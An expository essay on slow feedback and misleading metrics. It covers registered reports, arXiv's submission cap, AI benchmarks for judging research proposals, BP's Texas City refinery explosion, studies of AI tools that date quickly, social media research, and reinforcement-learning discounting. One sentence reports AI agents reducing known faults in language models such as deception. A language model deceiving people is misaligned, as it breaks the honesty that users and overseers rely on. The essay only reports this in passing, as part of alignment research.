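If the problem comes from rewarding results, journals can accept studies before the results are known. In a *registered report*, reviewers assess the question and the method, and the journal commits to publishing whatever the study finds. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Researchers may choose registered reports for their riskier ideas, so the gap probably overstates the format's effect. The gap is still very large, and researchers who ask worthwhile questions and report honestly should not be right 96% of the time.

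Replication markets can quickly estimate whether the findings of existing papers will replicate. Traders buy contracts that pay out if a finding replicates, and the price serves as a forecast. *Predicting Replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four projects with 103 findings, about half of which replicated, and found that the market was right in 73% of cases. That is accurate enough to decide which papers to test first. But settling the contracts requires real replications, so some still have to be run, for the same reason that a platform has to keep running some long experiments.

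Software can detect some problems immediately. Statcheck recalculates the significance of a result from the statistics reported with it. When Nuijten and colleagues ran it in 2016 on more than 250,000 results from eight psychology journals, half of the papers had at least one inconsistency, and about one in eight had one that might change a conclusion. Similar programs search for duplicated images and could have found some in the amyloid paper. These programs take little effort to run, but they detect only problems visible in the published paper, so they will miss a competent forger who invents the raw data and then analyses them correctly.

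### More papers, and the same number of people to check them

In Smaldino and McElreath's model, even the most careless laboratory can test only one hypothesis a round, because bad studies take time too. AI has raised that limit. Monthly submissions to arXiv, where scientists in physics, mathematics, computer science and other fields post papers before peer review, roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and roughly doubled again in the next two, to 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, so volunteer moderators had to restrain only the few people who far exceeded it. The submissions of September 2026 led to almost 9,000 support tickets.

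Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has therefore limited each person to two submissions a month, a measure Boboris calls a stopgap. Moderators had reported more papers of narrow scope and more studies split into several articles. The chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council told Gault (2026) that a small proportion of authors submit many poor papers, which can delay everyone else's by days or weeks. In May, arXiv had already announced one-year bans for authors who plainly hadn't checked what a language model wrote for them, though Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reported doubts that anyone could enforce the rule at scale.

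Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap makes the pace of science depend on the free time of volunteers, when someone working with AI can now get from one question to the next in days. Rejected submissions also count towards the limit. The objection has some force, since the cap restricts careful, prolific authors as much as careless ones. The cap also does little to slow the process in the model, because two papers a month is far more than most scientists write, and a person who can generate twenty results may submit the two most striking. Moderators do not peer review submissions, so even a paper they have time to read can be unsound.

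### Can AI judge research before the results are in?

AI might also do some of the checking. It seems promising for finding errors in finished papers, but the most valuable judgement comes earlier, when someone decides which study is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested that judgement in AI safety, where researchers often study risks from systems that don't exist yet and have no result to check their work against.

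Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored 135 research proposals written by a language model from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about. A model passes an item by choosing the proposal that this researcher preferred.

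Other researchers' scores matched these choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time, and most others were indistinguishable from guessing. The models failed partly because they gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered its question, although they were instructed not to. On pairs written for different questions, Fable 5 reached 69%.

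Baig and colleagues found that, before any discussion or filtering, researchers agreed with each other on 53% of comparisons, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The 77% therefore describes an unusually clear set of cases. A reader commenting on *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The schedule supports this objection, since it allowed 90 minutes for five groups of three proposals, or six minutes per proposal.

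Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this task, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. When a model and the experts disagree, it is uncertain which is right, because nobody has carried out the proposals and waited to see which ones mattered.

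Other tests have versions of the same difficulty. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions, with peer reviewers' soundness scores as the answer key. *IdeaTaste* (2026) comes closer to using outcomes, since it gives models the literature up to 2025 and compares their proposals with what the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. However, a year is a short wait, and a field that rewards weak methods will publish more weak work the following year, so a model could score well by predicting that work.

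AI does far better where results come back quickly. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI development and let them design successive experiments within a budget of computing time and at most 120 hours. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the experts' score with less than half the computing time. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents reduced ten known faults in language models, such as deception, and their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers. Each attempt took about half an hour of training and was then scored on a benchmark. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar split in political economy, where the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published ones but mostly failed to choose better questions.

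Mathematics can be checked faster than any other field. An author can write a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, and know that it is correct as soon as the program finishes. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the author intended, but they don't have to wait years for a replication. Verification doesn't show whether the theorem was worth proving, and that can take much longer to learn. George Boole published his algebra of logic in the mid-nineteenth century, and its largest use became apparent only in 1937, when Claude Shannon showed that it describes electrical switching circuits. A mathematics department that rewards verified theorems may have to wait just as long to learn which of them matter, even though it can be sure they are all true.

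## Safety decline at BP's Texas City refinery

The safety of an oil refinery is hard to see because a refinery can become more dangerous for years without a serious accident. Its managers, meanwhile, count profits every quarter and minor injuries every month. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, near Houston, killed 15 people and injured 180, eight months after the refinery's managers had reported their lowest injury rate ever.

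### The explosion

According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), workers were restarting a unit that made ingredients for gasoline. For more than three hours, they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without letting any out. The tower's gauge covered only part of the bottom nine feet. Sixteen minutes before the explosion, the liquid stood at 158 feet, but the control room display showed 7.9 feet. A separate alarm for high levels did not sound.

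The liquid overflowed and spurted from a 1950s vent stack. No owner had ever connected the stack to a flare, which would have burned the escaping fuel safely. A cloud of vapour formed, and an idling pickup truck probably ignited it. All the dead were contractors working in or around temporary trailers, some as close as 121 feet to the equipment.

According to EHS Today's *BP* (2005), BP's final report stressed that staff had not followed procedures. The Chemical Safety Board agreed that staff had made mistakes, but it traced the causes to more than a decade of decisions by people far from the tower.

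### Budget cuts and short tenures

BP took over the refinery when it merged with Amoco in 1999. Three years later a new site director judged the plant "in complete decline". BP's head of refining asked why and was told internally that Amoco and then BP had cut yearly maintenance spending by 41% between 1992 and 1999, and capital spending by 84% between 1992 and 2000. Some of these cuts followed an order from BP's chief executive to reduce cash costs by at least 25% after the merger. The head of one BP refinery thought a cut that large was unsafe and refused to make it in full, but Texas City came close to the target. Its central training department eventually shrank from 28 people to eight.

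Managers also put off repairs and improvements. In 2002 engineers proposed connecting the old vent stack to a flare, but BP chose a cheaper option. In 2003 an inspector recommended examining a furnace's outlet pipe, but nobody examined it. Workers later found that the pipe was wearing thin, but managers restarted the unit without repairing it. The pipe burst in March 2004 and caused a fire that cost $30 million.

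Maintenance spending rose by 33% in 2003 and 2004, but much of the increase paid for breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. An industry comparison then showed that Texas City was spending more on maintenance than similar refineries, so its managers set a goal of closing the gap. In late 2004, BP's refining executives asked for another 25% budget cut. The refinery's manager argued that the cut was too deep and got less than half of it restored.

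Few managers stayed long enough to see the results of their decisions. The refinery had nine plant managers between 1997 and the investigation, five of them from 2001 to 2003. Safety consultants from the Telos Group surveyed 1,080 employees in late 2004 and said they had never seen so many leadership changes in so short a time. They reported that managers watched individual injuries closely because these immediately counted for or against them, while avoiding the cost of maintaining equipment was more acceptable because "the consequences might occur later, on someone else's watch".

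None of this proves that anyone knowingly risked lives to save money. BP appointed an outside panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine its five American refineries. The Baker panel (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) did not find enough information to conclude whether BP had ever intentionally withheld money from safety, but it concluded that the company had not always provided enough.

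### Why injury rates missed the danger

BP judged safety mainly by the number of recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers each year. Most such injuries are slips, falls, strains and blows, which training, harnesses and machine guards can often prevent. The risk of a major fuel release depends on other things, such as the thickness of pipes, the condition of valves and alarms, and the number of people in the control room. A refinery can therefore reduce its injury rate while its pipes corrode and a major release becomes more likely.

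The injury rate is even less informative because it can stay flat while the risk of a major explosion rises. Suppose a refinery has 20 minor injuries a year, and neglect raises its risk of a major explosion from once in a hundred years to once in ten. The next year, it will probably still have about 20 injuries and no explosion.

BP had reasons to track personal safety. In 2003, road accidents caused 70% of deaths among its employees and contractors worldwide, and regulators required companies to record injuries. The federal workplace safety agency also chose which plants to inspect partly by their injury rates. In the Baker panel's view, BP was wrong to treat a low injury rate as evidence that the risk of explosions was under control.

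The refinery's bonus formula reinforced the mistake. Safety made up 10% of it and cost-related measures made up 50%. In 2003 managers removed the share of process-safety tasks (those meant to prevent fires, explosions and chemical releases) completed on time, which left the injury rate as the only safety measure in the formula for 2003 and 2004. On-time completion fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the refinery's process safety manager linked the fall to the change in the formula. Over the same two years, recorded leaks and other escapes of material rose from 399 to 607.

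Three workers died at Texas City in 2004. BP's senior refining managers considered intervening further but decided against it because the injury rate had improved. On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, the refinery's manager told supervisors that safety performance that year "may be the best ever".

BP already had evidence that days lost to injury were a poor guide to process safety. Three serious incidents at its refinery in Grangemouth, Scotland, had shown this in 2000, and three BP engineers, including the process safety manager at Texas City, published an article warning of it in 2004.

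### How cutting maintenance can look like good management

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) explains why capable managers can run down an organisation without noticing. It treats capability, such as sound equipment and skilled staff, as a stock that builds up and wears away slowly. A manager whose output is too low can invest in capability, but this takes people away from production and makes results worse before they get better. The manager can instead press people to work harder and skip maintenance, which raises output immediately. The equipment keeps running for a while because of earlier maintenance. When it begins to fail, output drops, the pressure rises, and there is even less time for upkeep. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap.

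The delay also leads managers to misdiagnose the problem. When they put pressure on staff, performance improves quickly, so they conclude that the staff had not been trying hard enough. They don't connect the later breakdowns with the maintenance they skipped. Texas City's managers reasoned similarly when they blamed unsafe acts for 90% of injuries and responded to critical audits in 2004 with stricter discipline.

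An example with invented figures shows how the accounts can mislead. A plant in good condition earns $100 million a year before maintenance, and full maintenance costs $20 million a year. One manager halves maintenance for three years. Each year of neglect lowers annual earnings by $4 million, starting the following year, until someone makes up the missed work. Her successor returns to full maintenance and spends another $10 million a year on the backlog, which restores $4 million of annual earnings each year.

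| Year | Profit with full maintenance ($m) | Profit with cuts, then repairs ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 90 |
| 2 | 80 | 86 |
| 3 | 80 | 82 |
| 4 | 80 | 58 |
| 5 | 80 | 62 |
| 6 | 80 | 66 |

The first manager outperforms the careful alternative every year and leaves $18 million ahead of it. Her successor, who repairs the plant, falls $54 million short of it and so has the worse record. Over the six years, the plant loses $36 million compared with the careful alternative.

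The successor could avoid this by continuing the cuts. Profits in his three years would then be $78 million, $74 million and $70 million, each higher than if he had made the repairs. If he also expects to leave after three years, neglect is again better for his career, and the third manager inherits a plant in even worse condition. Holding back some of each manager's pay until later results are known may help.

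### Voters and disaster preparedness

Politicians face a similar problem, because voters give them little credit for floods that levees prevent. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared county results in US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending in their county, but Healy and Malhotra found no such reward for preparedness spending. They estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness was worth about $15 in avoided future damage.

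If both findings are right, a president gains more votes by paying for damage than by preventing it at a fraction of the cost. But the government did not distribute the money at random. A county that receives a lot of disaster relief may also get a presidential visit and favourable news coverage, either of which could win votes. Preparedness spending was also much smaller, so a modest effect on votes would be hard to detect.

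Voters may not know about preparedness spending, in which case "myopic" is the wrong word for them. Politicians have the same incentive either way, though publicity would work better against ignorance than against impatience. The $15 figure is the less certain of the two results. A few large storms cause much of the damage in any period, so the estimate could be quite different in another decade. The best projects may also have been paid for already by the time a government doubles its budget.

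### Indicators that move before an accident

The Baker panel recommended that BP track two kinds of process-safety indicator. *Leading indicators* describe the state of the safeguards, such as the number of overdue inspections. *Lagging indicators* count past failures, such as leaks. Leaks are much more common than explosions, so even a lagging indicator can give warning of a disaster. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published a standard set of indicators that covers leaks, occasions when a safety device had to act, and lapses in routine work.

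The two kinds of indicator conflicted at Texas City. Leaks rose between 2002 and 2004, which fits a plant in decline. But the number of overdue inspections fell over the same period, from 2,105 to 1,788, so an executive who followed only that figure would have seen another improvement. Equipment can fail even when inspections are up to date, and the panel warned that leading indicators are "not absolutely predictive".

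The figures were also unreliable. One refinery counted each overdue inspection point on a pipe, while another counted a whole piping system as one item. BP's refinery at Cherry Point, in Washington State, reported almost no overdue inspections, but the panel's engineers found several there and doubted the data. Measures of completed tasks are especially easy to meet without doing the work. Before the explosion, staff at Texas City had ticked off steps in the startup procedure that nobody had carried out.

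There is little direct evidence that any of these indicators predicts major accidents, and such evidence is slow to collect because the accidents are rare. If 100 refineries each had a major accident once a century on average, there would be about one a year among them. If half had poor scores on an indicator and twice the true risk of the others, researchers would need about 70 accidents, or about 70 years of data, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could test more quickly whether overdue inspections predict leaks, but they would then have to assume that leaks predict explosions.

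BP's refinery in Toledo, Ohio, shows how hard individual cases are to interpret. It recorded 99 leaks in 2005, more than five times as many as Carson, Cherry Point or Whiting, the company's other refineries outside Texas City. Toledo had a fatal fire in 2022, which the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025) compares with the Texas City explosion. The fire is very weak evidence that the leak count was a good predictor, because the refinery's staff and equipment had changed in the seventeen years between them.

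Safety indicators are still useful because they identify faults, such as leaks and broken alarms, that someone can fix whether or not they predict an explosion. They are less suitable as targets for bonuses, since managers can reduce a count of overdue inspections by changing what they count. The response to Texas City is also easier to measure by work completed than by risk removed. AIHA's *On 20th Anniversary of Fatal Refinery Disaster, CSB Reflects on Lessons Learned* (2025) reports that 25 of the Chemical Safety Board's 26 recommendations had been successfully closed.

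### Hindsight and the plants that did not explode

After a plant explodes, investigators will find warnings in its files. They seldom search the files of plants that didn't explode, so nobody knows how many contain similar warnings. The Baker panel's findings allow a partial comparison. It found tolerance of serious departures from safe practice at all five refineries, only one of which had suffered a disaster on this scale. Operators had also often made the same error with the same tower without causing an explosion, filling it above the range of its gauge in more than three-quarters of startups in the previous five years.

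Some of the warnings at Texas City were less prophetic than they sound. A business plan dated eight days before the explosion said the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". But 23 people had died there in the previous 30 years. If those deaths had occurred one at a time and at random, the chance of at least one in any 18-month period would have been about two in three. The refinery's ordinary record was therefore enough to justify the plan's forecast of a death, and the plan did not predict an accident that would kill 15 people in one afternoon, as the explosion did.

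The case that the refinery was unusually dangerous depends less on hindsight. The 2002 study had already warned of a major accident, citing more than 80 releases of flammable material in two years. The refinery had two more serious equipment failures within five months after the explosion, and one caused $30 million in damage. Managers also knew before the startup that the tower's gauge was faulty. Restarting the unit without repairing the gauge would have been a bad decision even if the tower had drained normally that day.

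Managers usually go unpunished for bad decisions of this kind. Suppose, again with invented odds, that neglect raises the yearly chance of a $1.5 billion disaster from 0.1% to 1%. The expected annual loss rises by $13.5 million, more than the $10 million the manager in the earlier example saved on maintenance. Yet she has a 97% chance of completing her three years without a disaster, and her successor's chance is almost as good.

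## Studies of digital technology that arrive after it has changed

Companies change apps and chatbots every few weeks, so researchers who study how a product affects people may get a sound answer about a version that nobody uses any more. Refineries change more slowly. The vent stack at Texas City dated from the 1950s, so what an engineer learned about it in 1985 would still have applied in 2005.

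The table compares four sets of results by what the researchers tested, when they collected their data and what people were using when the results came out.

| Study | Tool tested | Data collected | Results published | In use by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics in Turkey | GPT-4 | Autumn 2023 | July 2024, and in a journal in 2025 | GPT-4o, then reasoning models such as o3 |
| Chatbots and loneliness | GPT-4o | Four weeks between October 2024 and March 2025 | March 2025 | GPT-4o, until GPT-5 replaced it as the default that August |
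| Experienced programmers | Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | February to June 2025 | July 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and early coding agents |
| Programmers, follow-up | Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex | From August 2025 | February 2026 | Newer versions of those agents |

These researchers worked quickly, and the chatbot results came out while people were still using the same model. But they managed this by measuring outcomes early, in one case only minutes after the students had used the tool. A team that waited five years to check on the students or the chatbot users would have learned about software that no longer existed.

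### An exam straight after practice

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested how practising mathematics with GPT-4 affects students. Nearly 1,000 students at a large high school took part in four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students worked through practice problems and then took a closed-book exam with very similar problems.

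The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three ways of practising. The first group had only their books and notes. The second could also use GPT Base, an ordinary chat version of GPT-4. The third could instead add GPT Tutor, which had the teachers' solutions and instructions to give hints but not answers. The table shows the approximate share of marks each group earned.

| | Practice | Exam |
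|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

Practice scores would have been a poor surrogate for learning. GPT Base raised them by almost half but lowered exam scores by 17%, and GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores with no detectable effect on the exam. Students who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less.

The exam also came immediately after practice, so it can't show what students remembered at the end of the year, or whether they would have learned to use the chatbot better over several months. GPT-4 gave the right answer to the practice problems only 51% of the time, so the result may not apply to models in 2026 that make far fewer mistakes.

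### Four weeks with a chatbot

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 finished.

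People who used the chatbot more ended the month lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more, but the differences were small. An increase of one standard deviation in daily use was associated with 0.03 points more loneliness on a four-point scale and 0.10 points more emotional dependence on a five-point scale. Participants chose how long to talk beyond the required minimum, so becoming lonelier may have led people to use the chatbot more.

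On average, loneliness fell slightly over the month. But every participant used a chatbot, so there was no way to tell whether the chatbot or something else, such as the holidays, caused the drop. Random assignment did allow a fair comparison between voice and text. After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found slightly less loneliness and dependence among people who used voice. However, the voice versions also led people to talk for longer, and adjusting for something the treatment changed makes the comparison less reliable.

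The average participant used ChatGPT for 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the study required. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), examined about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode over three months. A small number of them accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. Most users' behaviour hardly changed, but a few had more such conversations over time. A month of light use provides little evidence about these people, and a month is too short to show whether someone who talks to a chatbot every evening gradually loses touch with friends.

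### Programmers who did not want to work without AI

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial whose result may have gone out of date within months. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each. Beforehand, they predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

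One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that newer models already needed much less guidance, and that anyone still citing the result three months later would be making a mistake. The participant had also kept some important or daunting tasks out of the study to avoid having to do them without AI.

This became a much bigger problem in the follow-up, which METR (2026) began in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the returning programmers and 4% less for the new ones. Both confidence intervals extend to 9% more time, so neither result rules out a slowdown. METR considers the data unreliable because many programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for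 the same reason. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more programmers to refuse.

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand. AI would save 10% of the time on seven of them and 70% on the other three, or 28% overall. If she keeps those three out of the study, the measured saving is only 10%. The spread of AI had begun to remove the comparison group, much as the spread of public preschools did in later preschool trials.

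Other methods give results sooner, but the evidence is weaker. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. Their median estimates were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. METR's own staff, who knew how badly programmers had misjudged their speed in the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of value.

Counting code avoids that kind of misjudgement, but it can mislead because AI can make programs longer without making them more useful. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of the company's researchers, assuming that a line of code was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree, and Becker and colleagues had timed tasks instead to avoid the problem of longer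 code.

### Social media and adolescents

Researchers have studied social media for much longer than chatbots, and they still disagree about whether it harms adolescents. In 2022 a London coroner found that online content had contributed to the death of Molly Russell, who died by suicide in 2017 at age 14. Orben and Matias (2025) point out in *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* that scientists were still debating whether and how such technologies cause harm. Between her death and the coroner's finding, Instagram, one of the platforms she had used, banned graphic images of self-harm.

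Cohort studies, which follow the same children for years, can show whether a change in social media use came before a change in mood. If a girl's use rises in spring and her mood worsens in autumn, the low mood in autumn can't have caused the earlier rise. But something else that summer, such as a move to a new school, might explain the change in mood.

The products also change while the children grow up. The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development Study enrolled nearly 12,000 American nine- and ten-year-olds from 2016 to 2018. TikTok absorbed an older app, Musical.ly, in August 2018, and Instagram added its own feed of short videos in 2020. Two hours a day on social media was therefore a different experience for these children at fifteen than at ten. Researchers who find a stronger link between social media use and low mood at fifteen can't easily tell whether the increase comes from the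 children's age, the new videos or the pandemic. A second cohort born several years later would help, because its members would meet the same products at different ages.

Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) write in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* that observational studies often find worrying associations, while randomised trials tend to find small, conflicting or no effects. Reviewers usually give more weight to the trials and conclude that people worry too much. Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that trials depend on assumptions too. For example, a girl who gives up Instagram for a month may feel left out because her friends still make plans there, even if the whole class would be happier without it. A trial that assigns individuals can measure the effect of her quitting alone, but not the effect of the whole class quitting.

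Those who believe that social media is harmful often rely on reports from the people closest to children. After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media* includes reports from parents, teachers and clinicians among its seven lines of evidence. In a 2025 survey that it cites, 44% of American parents named social media as the most negative influence on teenagers' mental health. These reports at least describe current products. But parents can't see how their child would have turned out without a phone, and what they read in the news affects what they blame.

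Research on chatbots and children could run into the same problems. *From social media to artificial intelligence* (Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should correct the recurring weaknesses of earlier studies before the expected wave of work on AI repeats them.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can change it cheaply but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Many of METR's programmers had quickly become so dependent on AI that they would not give it up for half their tasks, even when METR paid them.

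Digital products ease one side of Collingridge's dilemma, the difficulty of changing a technology once it is widely used. A company can change a recommendation feed for everyone overnight, whereas a motorway that turns out to be a mistake can stay in place for decades. But Collingridge also assumed that waiting would reveal a technology's effects, and when a product keeps changing, a government can wait until change is difficult and still have good evidence only about an older version.

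Collingridge advised governments to choose technologies and policies that would be cheap to correct if they turned out to be wrong, and to keep alternatives available. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem.

### Proposals for faster evidence

Orben and Matias want studies of digital technology to arrive sooner. ScienceBlog's *Science Lags Behind Breakneck Tech Development* quotes their warning that research "can be out of date by the time it is completed, let alone published". Part of the delay comes before a study begins. Funders often don't pay for research on a new technology until the public is already worried, and politicians then want answers at once.

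They propose a standard of "minimum viable evidence", the least evidence a government should need before it acts on a digital product. They also want researchers to learn about problems sooner by hearing from the people affected. According to Consumer Reports' *Bad If True*, Matias hopes the public can help document harms, which would give scientists and regulators an early warning.

Such reports can help investigators decide what to study, but not how often a product causes harm. ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users in early 2025. If one person in 10,000 has a mental health crisis in a given week for reasons unrelated to chatbots, about 40,000 users would have one each week even if ChatGPT had no effect. Some would have talked to ChatGPT shortly beforehand, and their families might sincerely blame it. Investigators would need to know whether crises were more common among users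 than among similar people who didn't use it.

Acting on weak evidence can also take away something useful. A ministry that read the Turkish results in 2024 and banned all chatbots from schools would have banned GPT Tutor as well, which did no detectable harm and might have helped if students had used it for longer. Laws change slowly, so a ban could outlast the product that prompted it.

These objections are strongest against measures that are burdensome or hard to undo. Turning off late-night notifications for children by default would be a small burden, and a government could reverse it within weeks, so fairly weak evidence of harm might be enough to justify it. A permanent ban on a service that millions of people find useful should require much stronger evidence. Regulators can also improve the evidence by requiring a company to introduce a change to a random half of its users first.

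### Findings that can outlast a product version

A finding about why a product has an effect may still apply after the product is gone. Bastani and colleagues considered two explanations for the lower exam scores: GPT-4's mistakes had misled the students, or the students had copied its answers without doing the thinking. A more accurate model would solve the first problem but not the second.

Evidence in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a working paper by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, suggests that students using GPT Base copied its answers. They did worse on practice problems where it tended to make logical errors, but these errors had no detectable effect on the matching exam problems. The students' most common message just asked for the answer.

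A later experiment tested this with a newer model and found a different result. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. Most of those who used AI chose GPT-4o. Access to AI raised scores on a test taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and about three-quarters of the gain remained a week later.

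The average effect had the opposite sign from the one in Turkey, but the explanation still fits. The undergraduates asked AI to explain concepts more often than to draft text. Those who mainly had it do the work wrote better essays at first, but this advantage disappeared when they wrote without AI a week later. The students chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them may explain part of this. Even so, the claim that copying answers prevents learning has held up better than the claim that chatbots lower exam scores.

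The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no significant difference between model versions in their effects on learning. This is only weak evidence that the version doesn't matter, because the analysis may have missed a moderate difference and the versions it discusses, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are both old.

Researchers can also repeat a comparison with each new version, but it has to be the same comparison each time, as the programming trials show. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, found that 96 Google engineers finished a set task about 21% faster with the AI tools of summer 2024. METR's results probably differ from this one because the tasks and programmers were different. If all these results were put in one series, AI would appear to have become much worse between 2024 and early 2025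 and then recovered.

METR came closer to a true repeat by inviting back its original programmers, but their pay, their choice of tasks and their willingness to work without AI had all changed. METR is now considering giving every programmer the same tasks. That would stop them from holding back the tasks where AI helps most, though assigned tasks are less like the work programmers normally do.

Records that begin before people adopt a technology are valuable because nobody can collect them afterwards. Fang and colleagues had no such records. Nearly half of their participants already used ChatGPT in text form at least a few times a week, so the first survey could not measure how lonely those participants had been before they started using it.

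*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) uses data from the mathematics platform ALEKS from 2015 to 2025 to compare word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require them to read and adjust a graph on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning from word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. The fall was 31% for high-school students, and ten-year-olds showed none. Response times in supervised tests did not change in this way, so it is unlikely that students had become faster at word problems.

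The students also seem to have learned less. In supervised placement tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A student who would otherwise have answered 60% correctly would now answer about 53% correctly. This estimate comes from only 6,698 answers, and the true fall in the odds could be from 2% to 44%. But it extends the Turkish result well beyond an exam taken straight after practice. In the earlier records, the time students spent on word problems had also not already been falling before ChatGPT.

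The comparison will get worse as AI improves, because it depends on graph problems being hard to hand over to a chatbot. A student whose AI can see the screen and move the mouse can hand over both kinds of problem. Rismanchian and colleagues could use the old records only because ALEKS had kept response times for years before anyone knew they would be useful. A cohort that starts today can provide the same kind of baseline for products that don't exist yet, but its researchers have to decide what to measure without knowing what those products will be.

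## Discounting and credit assignment in reinforcement learning

The managers at Texas City had short horizons partly because they changed jobs often. In reinforcement learning, an engineer sets the horizon directly by choosing a discount factor, which determines how much later rewards count, and a point at which to stop counting rewards. Researchers can therefore change one cause of short-sightedness at a time and see what a system learns.

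At each step of training, the system observes its situation, called the *state*, and takes an action. A program or a person then gives it a numerical reward. The system chooses actions using a rule called its *policy*, and training adjusts the policy so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. An *episode* is one bounded run of a task, such as a game of chess, and nothing that happens after it ends counts toward its reward.

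### The discounted return

Let r₀ be the reward at the current step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. Training usually aims to maximise the *discounted return*:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor. If it is 0, only the immediate reward counts, and if it is 1, every reward in the episode counts equally, however late it comes.

To see how far ahead a given γ looks, suppose the reward is 1 at every step forever. The return is then the sum of the weights, S = 1 + γ + γ² + … Multiplying S by γ gives the same series without its first term, so γS = S − 1, and therefore:

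S = 1 / (1 − γ)

Engineers call 1/(1 − γ) the *effective horizon* of a discount factor γ. At γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps, because an endless stream of equal rewards, once discounted, adds up to the same total as 100 undiscounted ones. Rewards more than 100 steps away still make up about 37% of the total weight, so the horizon is not a sharp cut-off.

Suppose a warehouse robot can get a reward of 1 now or start a job that yields a reward of 10 after 300 steps. At γ = 0.99, the delayed reward is worth 10 × 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.49, so the robot learns to take the immediate reward. The two rewards are worth the same when 10 × γ³⁰⁰ = 1, which is near γ = 0.9924, so raising γ by about a quarter of one percent is enough to reverse the robot's choice. At γ = 0.999, the delayed reward is worth about 7.4.

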